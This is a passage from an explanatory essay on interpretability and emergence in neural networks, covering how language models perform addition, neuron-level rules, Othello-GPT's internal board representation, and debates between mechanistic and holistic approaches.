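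Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so these lengths are only upper limits. Finding a short program shows that little had to be added to the network to bring out the ability, but a short program may exist even if nobody has found it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that researchers can calculate from an ordinary fine-tuning run. If $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on the $i$-th training example just before it learns from that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new examples, the measure is

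$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Suppose a network's loss on yes-or-no questions starts at 1 bit per question and ends at 0.1. The loss above that final level adds up to 18 bits if the drop comes after 20 examples, and 1,800 bits if it comes after 2,000. The first case looks more like bringing out an existing ability, and the second more like teaching a new one.

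However, a small total doesn't prove that an ability was latent, because one example can remove a lot of uncertainty about a rule, as Donoway and colleagues point out. If a cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, a single example reveals the key, even though the model couldn't have known it before. An early drop in loss can also come from learning the answer format, as many of the gains on GSM8K did.

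Measures like these are useful because prompts alone can badly understate what a model can do. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent ability and a missing one can produce the same score before fine-tuning. Qu taught some models only operation F and then gave them 300 examples that combined F with G. The models learned to use G in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform G by itself, so a direct test of G would have missed this ability.

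For safety testing, it may not matter much whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. If a small amount of fine-tuning gives a model a dangerous skill, other people with access to its weights could probably give it that skill too. Donoway and colleagues warn that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability using little data and computing power.

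## Addition inside large language models

Claim (d), that each component holds a fraction of the capability, was roughly true of the frequencies but false of the neurons in the small network that learned modular addition. Large language models are a harder test because nobody trained them specifically to add, and the components that help them add also have other functions. Researchers have traced how several of these models add, but not GPT-3, whose scores prompted much of the dispute.

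### Two paths to 95

When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, answers 36 + 59, one path through its layers estimates the size of the sum and another determines the last digit. It doesn't start with the last digits and carry a 1. Researchers found these paths by training a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using more interpretable units called features.

On the size path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

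The second network only approximates the first, so the researchers checked their account by changing the features' values inside the language model. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. If that feature had held a small share of the ability to add, we would expect the model to become slightly less sure of 95. Instead it made a specific mistake, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. (The 8 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 and not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.)

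The model needs the intermediate feature for "6 and 9" for much the same reason that XOR needs more than one unit. Suppose a single unit detected every pair of digits that adds up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. If the first digit $x$ contributes $u(x)$ to the unit's total and the second digit $y$ contributes $v(y)$, then

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

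If both totals on the left are above the unit's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The unit would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. Haiku avoids this by first detecting particular pairs of digits and then grouping the pairs whose sums end in the same digit.

### Adding scores and getting answers right

Neither path can produce the answer alone. The sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 199 possible values, and 20 of them end in 5. If the size path narrows the sum to the ten values from 88 to 97, 95 is the only one that ends in 5.

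A language model gives each possible answer $c$ a score $s_c$, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

As a made-up example, suppose each path adds 5 to the score of every answer that fits it, and all scores start at 0.

| Working paths | Score of 95 | Probability of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5% |
| Size only | 5 | 9% |
| Last digit only | 5 | 5% |
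| Both | 10 | 84% |

Each path contributes exactly half of the score, which fits claim (d) and explains its appeal. But the probability of a right answer is a better measure of a capability, and the separate probabilities of 9% and 5% add up to far less than 84%. By that measure, the two paths succeed jointly.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three public models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In each model, the vector for a number $a$ was close to

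$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. The number has a position on a straight line and on four circles, one for each period $T$. Its position on the circle with period 10 depends only on its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 100 indicates its size. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole shape a generalised helix.

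To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the right number's vector. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score 86% as much as inserting the actual vector did. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix's directions did roughly as much damage as removing the number's whole vector.

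Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as the small network does. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

If the model then scored the possible answers as the small network did, with equal weight on each period, these would be the results:

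| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 or 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The short periods separate 95 from its neighbours, the long one separates it from 85 and 105, and only the straight line can rule out 195. Haiku's two paths divide the work in much the same way. Some parts also seem more dispensable than others. Removing period 10 would still leave the right answer well ahead of its neighbours, because periods 2 and 5 together fix the last digit, but removing period 100 would leave 85, 95 and 105 tied.

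In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two numbers to the last position in the text. Of the 20 most important heads, 11 do only this. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two numbers' helices into the helix for the sum. They suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the small network.

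### Neurons that follow simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual MLP neurons in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but concentrated on Llama 3 8B. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond when an operand is even, when it has a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or when the two operands are equal.

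A neuron whose rule depends on both operands usually raises the scores of the results that fit the rule. Neurons that respond to only one operand often pass information to later layers instead. For 226 − 68, several neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score, though no single neuron picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb with no overall procedure.

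In the second half of Llama 3 8B's layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each of the four basic arithmetic operations. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. They counted a match when the rule predicted at least 60% of the problems to which a neuron contributed most, so a matched neuron's rule may fail to predict up to 40% of those problems.

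Having more of these neurons did not guarantee a right answer. In a comparison of 50 problems the model got right and 50 it got wrong, the wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This counts against the version of claim (d) in which an ability simply grows with the number of components.

They also tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. Neurons took on their final rules gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their rules until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution from all rule-following neurons. Removing the relevant neurons already harmed accuracy at step 23,000, so the rules had not replaced some earlier method during that period. But step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint at which the model did arithmetic well, so the steady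 accumulation of rules afterward doesn't show whether the ability first appeared suddenly.

### One algorithm or many rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm, and Nikankin and colleagues deny that there is one, although both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They disagree partly because they looked at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a wave with period 10, and a neuron that responds to a range of results may follow a slower wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of a straight line and waves with the helix's four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these approximations preserved about 75% of the performance. Many of the rules may therefore be a rotation seen one neuron at a time.

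Other kinds of rules may account for the remaining quarter. Haiku has features for sums that begin with particular digits, such as 950 to 959, and a few smooth waves describe these features poorly. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses, and they found weaker evidence for it in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Models that split numbers into single digits must also combine the digits.

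The disagreement matters most for emergence as a new level of description. If the model adds by rotating the helix, which has nine coordinates, then a few variables are enough to predict its answers, much as five waves were in the small network. A list of rules for 3,200 neurons is shorter than the full list of weights, but it is hardly a new level of description.

The two groups also measured somewhat different abilities. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added instructions because these improved the results, and GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and gave the model only the addition problem, and it got 23% right.

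### What happens when parts are removed

If a model's ability to add passed Wimsatt's tests for a plain sum of its components' contributions, as claim (d) implies, removing a component would reduce that ability only by the component's share, and it wouldn't matter which component was removed.

| What the researchers removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| All neurons that follow one rule (Llama 3 8B) | Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95% |
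| 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the problem (Pythia-6.9B) | Accuracy on that problem fell to nearly zero |
| The same number of rule-following neurons, chosen at random (Pythia-6.9B) | Accuracy fell much less |
| The feature for "ends in 6" (Haiku, 36 + 59) | The answer changed to 98 |

The first row looks most like a proportional loss. Each problem relies on several rules, so the others can often make up for a missing one. But the 29 points are an average over problems, and on each problem the remaining rules either still ranked the right answer first or did not.

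The next two rows show that the neurons are not interchangeable. Which neurons a problem loses matters much more than how many. The ability does divide into shares in one sense, because each neuron covers some problems and not others. But a neuron that covers a problem supports many wrong answers along with the right one. For example, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 need not support 158 any more than 157.

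In Llama 3 8B, one attention head mainly moves the first number to the last position, another the second number, and a third the operator. Each head supplies an input to the addition rather than performing a third of it. If the model were adding 36 and 59 without the head that moves 59, the later layers would have nothing to add to 36, unless another head moved the same information.

A component's contribution also depends on what the rest of the network does with it. In Haiku, the features for 4 + 5 normally push the model toward answering 9. When the problem is (4 + 5) × 3, they also supply the 9 to later features that lead to 27. The feature for "6 and 9" is active even when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the model can find the volume's year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. The feature supplies a last digit in both addition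 problems and this citation, and other components determine how the model uses that digit.

### An algorithm spread over weight matrices

Addition is even harder to locate in weights than in neurons, features or heads. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2025) trained small transformers on addition, multiplication and $x^2 + y^2$ at the same time, all modulo 97. The tasks used the same layers but had separate outputs.

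Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. Xu took the change that training had made to each weight matrix in the shared layers and kept only its 64 largest patterns. That was half of them in the two smaller networks and a quarter in the largest. In the networks trained with the strongest weight decay, average accuracy fell from about 99% to between 3% and 8% (guessing would give 1%). With the weakest weight decay, it fell to between 67% and 87%. Xu cut down all the matrices at once, so small errors in each may have compounded.

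Xu calls this "holographic encoding", but the name is misleading for the networks with strong weight decay. A fragment of a hologram still shows the whole scene, only less clearly, which would fit claim (d). These networks could do almost nothing when only the largest patterns in every matrix were kept. Their ability depended on many small patterns working together, and the large patterns did not contain a weaker version of it.

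Xu also reconstructed the networks from the main directions in which their weights had moved during training. With five directions, average accuracy was between 93% and 99%. Xu compares the directions to a simple blueprint for a complicated building, but the result is weaker evidence of a compact description than it may seem. Each direction specifies a change to every weight, so five of them contain more numbers than the weights they describe. The directions also come from checkpoints of the same training run, and the later checkpoints probably resemble the finished network already.

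Havlík was right that abilities are spread over all the weight matrices, at least in these small networks, but researchers can still find the part of the computation that serves one task. Xu found ten directions to which the loss on addition was especially sensitive, and removed them from the weights. Accuracy on addition fell by 10 to 35 percentage points, while accuracy on the other two tasks changed by less than one point.

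### Contributing to an ability and containing it

Many researchers had given up on explaining models in terms of single neurons, because a neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into clearer features. Recent work has made neurons look more useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits described in terms of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits described in terms of these features.

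Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a public language model, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. Cammarata calls the essay's overall view a working hypothesis.

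Even if each neuron has only one function, a prediction can depend on a great many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 public models had to keep active on each token to avoid a noticeable rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons. Larger models may therefore have clearer parts and still take longer to explain.

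Many parts of a model can contribute to an ability without each part containing it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied how language models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. When they examined what these neurons added to the model's output, they mostly found concepts related to the fact, rather than faint copies of the fact itself. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

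One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the model names the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The two facts are otherwise unrelated. Other parts of the network have to determine when "John" is the right answer, so the neuron doesn't contain half of either fact.

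## Othello boards, and whether knowing the parts explains the whole

Language models spread factual recall and arithmetic over many components, and it is often unclear which few variables, if any, would predict their answers. This is easier to check in a network that predicts moves in a board game, because researchers can say in advance that the variables should be the squares of the board.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

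In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. It has 25 million parameters and learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or that C4 is next to B4. After training, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It couldn't have memorised the games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

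### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. At the best layer, probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with at least 25% on an untrained network. Simpler linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, even on the trained network.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, and linear probes can read this almost perfectly. To find a disc's color, a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. This is XOR again, which no single linear unit can compute.

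High accuracy can still be misleading, because much of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on simple summaries of the moves, such as who played on a square and how long ago, that left out any changes of colour. These classifiers got 81% of squares right. The linear "mine or yours" probe got about 99% right, closing 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. The linear black-or-white probe got 74%, which is below the baseline.

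To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each wrongly included or missing move as an error. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For boards that no legal game could reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The edit did not include a list of legal moves, so the network must have computed them itself.

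Later work shows that a network does not always use the board that can be read from its activations. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same kind of network on four versions of the game. They used linear probes to read the board, then changed the colour of one disc by pushing the activations along the probes' directions. In the table, a probe score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing a square's most common state. An edit score of +1 means the network's predictions match the edited board, and −1 means they still match the original.

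| Rules | Probe score | Edit score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Discs may go beside any disc of the player's colour; trapped discs change colour | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Same placement rule, but discs never change colour | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement rule, but discs never change colour | 1.000 | −0.95 |

The two middle edit scores varied considerably between seeds. In the last version, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. The probe was perfect even on an untrained network. The trained network never had to represent colour separately from position, and editing the colour had no effect.

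### Many local rules

A person following an Othello game updates the board after each move, but a transformer can't easily do this. If it finishes working out the board in layer 5, layer 5 at the next move can read only what layer 4 computed at earlier moves, which is an unfinished board. The network therefore has to reconstruct each board from the whole list of moves, in only eight layers.

OthelloGPT seems to work out the state of the board largely with local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule is only approximate, because the neuron responds to whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not to whose discs are on them. It sometimes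 pushes them the wrong way, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by training small decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active each neuron would be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal. When they replaced such neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still chose legal moves, but when they removed the neurons, its performance dropped sharply.

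The rules are only part of the mechanism. For 48 of the squares, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that matched one pattern and looked at positions where that pattern made the move legal. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore do what the trees predict, but other components usually keep the move's probability from falling that far.

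### What counts as emergence for Krakauer and colleagues

For Krakauer and colleagues, the higher-level variables of an emergent system must "screen off" the details, meaning that once we know the variables, the details add little to our predictions. In Othello-GPT, the variables would be the squares and the player to move. If they screen off the history, two lists of moves $x$ and $x'$ that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, should produce nearly the same predictions:

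$$P(\text{next move} \mid x) \approx P(\text{next move} \mid x')$$

A sudden rise in a test score doesn't show that a capability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues point out that water freezes as a single quantity, temperature, changes, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines huge amounts of text with millions of interdependent weights. Performance can also jump without any reorganisation. A program may fail until a programmer adds the last control loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that improvement emergent.

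Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems from "knowledge-in" systems. In knowledge-out systems, such as fluids and crystals, simple parts interacting in simple ways produce complex behaviour. Knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in complex structure from their surroundings. Training adjusts every weight of a network individually, so it might program in the behaviour that we later find surprising. Krakauer and colleagues still allow for emergence in knowledge-in systems, but they ask for evidence of both the internal mechanism and the higher-level property it produces.

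Othello-GPT is a knowledge-in system, since training on 20 million games determined its weights. But the games contained only moves, so the network had to construct its own representation of the board.

### Whether the board screens off the moves

The best evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves comes from a second experiment by Brodjian and colleagues. They trained a separate network to convert a board into activations, then overwrote all of Othello-GPT's activations for the latest move at one layer with that network's output. The replacement contained no information about the order of the moves. In standard Othello, the predictions still followed the edited board, with an edit score of +0.81. Edits worked best about halfway through the network, and the later layers seemed to compute the legal moves without going back to the move history.

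The board representation also doesn't depend much on the tokens. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained one network on two copies of Othello that used different tokens for the same squares. The probe directions for the two copies looked unrelated, but a single rotation aligned them almost exactly. Applying that rotation to the network's activations on moves from one copy made it predict the corresponding moves in the other, and this worked at every layer except the last. In networks trained on two games with different rules, probes for one game could edit the board in the second almost as well as the second game's own probes.

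However, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that the probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves grows as a game goes on, reaching 7.1% near the end. They also describe earlier work on a version trained on championship games instead of random ones. That network's predictions depended on the earlier moves as well as the current board, and it sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

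Networks trained on chess moves have a similar weakness. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested them against opponents that chose moves to provoke mistakes. For most networks, at least one opponent succeeded almost every time. A network can therefore follow the rules in ordinary games without reliably tracking the board in every game.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks would use the board in a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on a few examples. A transformer that had learned Othello was no better than one starting from random weights at giving the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. The first scored 0.703 and the second 0.708, where 1 is perfect. The Othello transformer tended to treat different boards alike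 if they allowed the same next moves. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so this experiment mostly shows what the network can easily learn next, and is weaker evidence about what it uses to predict Othello moves.

### Their verdict and the board

Othello-GPT meets some of Krakauer and colleagues' five conditions for emergence better than others.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from Othello networks |
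|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding similar components produces a new organisation with a short description | Little; the main experiments did not vary size |
| Criticality | The organisation changes abruptly as some quantity changes | None in these experiments |
| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal representation | Strong for standard Othello, because editing the board changes the moves |
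| Novel bases | The system finds a new internal "alphabet" for regularities | Good; "mine", "yours" and "empty" were not in the input |
| Generalisation | What the system learns for one task helps with different tasks | Mixed; networks share a board between games they trained on, but fine-tuning on new tasks went badly |

They consider Othello-GPT a possible case of emergence through compression, but hesitate for two reasons. One is that the internal model may be a large "bag of heuristics". This seems right about how the network computes the board, but it doesn't rule out a new level of description. Fluid dynamics works even though the motion of the molecules is complicated. The short description covers what the network represents and which moves follow from it, though there may be no short description of how the network works out the board from the moves already played.

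Their other reason is that there was "only weak evidence" that the board representation was responsible for the network's legal moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues instead that the editing experiments show the representation determines the output. That seems closer to the truth for networks trained on random games of standard Othello, especially now that researchers have set the represented board by overwriting a single layer.

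Krakauer and colleagues conclude more broadly that the evidence for emergence in language models is provocative but incomplete. The Othello results support their demand for evidence from inside the network. Brodjian and colleagues' four networks all predicted moves well, and the board could be read from each of them, but only experiments on the activations showed which networks used it. We can also infer little from one good case in a small network about how many of a large language model's abilities have a comparable description.

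They distinguish this from "emergent intelligence", which they think remains unproven in language models. By intelligence they mean doing "more with less": adapting a few compact ideas to many problems. A calculator has many capabilities but can't draw an analogy between them. Othello-GPT's difficulty with new tasks fits that distinction.

### The case for studying networks as wholes

Some critics think that explaining networks through their neurons and circuits is a mistake. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, gives three arguments, the first of which is about complex systems.

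1. Large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections.
2. Scientists understand such systems by starting from higher-level patterns. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air.
3. Therefore researchers should study networks from the top down, instead of building up from neurons and circuits.

The second is about compression.

1. People can grasp only short explanations.
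2. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture its behaviour, a much simpler model would probably do.
3. Shortening an explanation removes unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.
4. Therefore an explanation that people can grasp will leave out much of what matters for safety.

The third argument is based on the field's record. Some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the circuit worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had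 done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Other holists appeal to computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to run it.

1. Even with perfect knowledge of water molecules, predicting how water will behave in a new situation means simulating all of them.
2. Large language models are probably like this too.
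3. Therefore knowledge of their components won't tell us how they will behave, and we have to study the whole system in action.

### Parts, organisation and context

The argument from complex systems works against explanations that describe each part in isolation, but few philosophers who defend mechanistic explanation want explanations of that kind. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that researchers should work out the functional organisation of a whole system, as biologists do with organisms. *Getting over Atomism* (Burnston, 2021) accepts that a part's function can depend on its context and on what other parts are doing, but argues that we can still divide a system into parts with functions as long as we specify the context.

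For example, the effect of the A4-move neuron on the final board depends on which other neurons correct it. A good explanation would include those neurons, just as an explanation of the XOR network has to include its connections.

The contrast between top-down and bottom-up research is less sharp than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest. They favour representation engineering, a top-down approach that reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers did this in the Othello experiments when they edited the model's representation of the board, yet those experiments are also standard examples of mechanistic interpretability, the bottom-up approach. A circuit found by intervention is a higher-level description too, because it groups many weights into a few components with stated roles and ignores the rest. Singh and colleagues could replace neurons with short rules about the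 board because most details of the weights behind those neurons made little difference.

The compression argument is stronger. A short program can apply Othello's rules without error, so a network with 25 million parameters can have a short and useful description. But that description doesn't predict which illegal moves the network will sometimes choose. To explain those, researchers would need the messy local rules. The chess results show how much a network's mistakes can matter when an opponent is looking for them.

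Nobody has shown that the behaviours people care about in language models are irreducible, meaning that they can be predicted only by running the model. A process can be irreducible in detail and still be predictable at a higher level. We have to run Othello-GPT to get its exact probabilities, but in standard Othello we can usually tell from the board which moves it will favour. Irreducibility would also limit behavioural testing, which covers only the inputs that someone has tried. Mechanistic research itself involves running the network, changing something inside it and running it again. Holists who only ask for research at several levels don't disagree with this.

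The objection based on the poor record is harder to answer. Several of the failures came from methods that lacked controls, such as a comparison with a random network. The Othello experiments included such controls, but better controls don't make a large model quicker to explain.

### How much researchers can explain so far

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, but Barez and colleagues conclude that people still don't understand how neural networks work and can't reliably control them.

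The survey's figure of 60–80% for a typical circuit, mentioned earlier, applies to one behaviour at a time, so it isn't the share of a model that researchers understand. Researchers also usually choose behaviours they expect to be able to analyse, and the figure doesn't measure how many of a frontier model's behaviours have a known circuit. Even in Othello-GPT, which is tiny and does only one thing, the decision trees accounted well for fewer than half of the neurons in the layer that Singh and colleagues highlighted.
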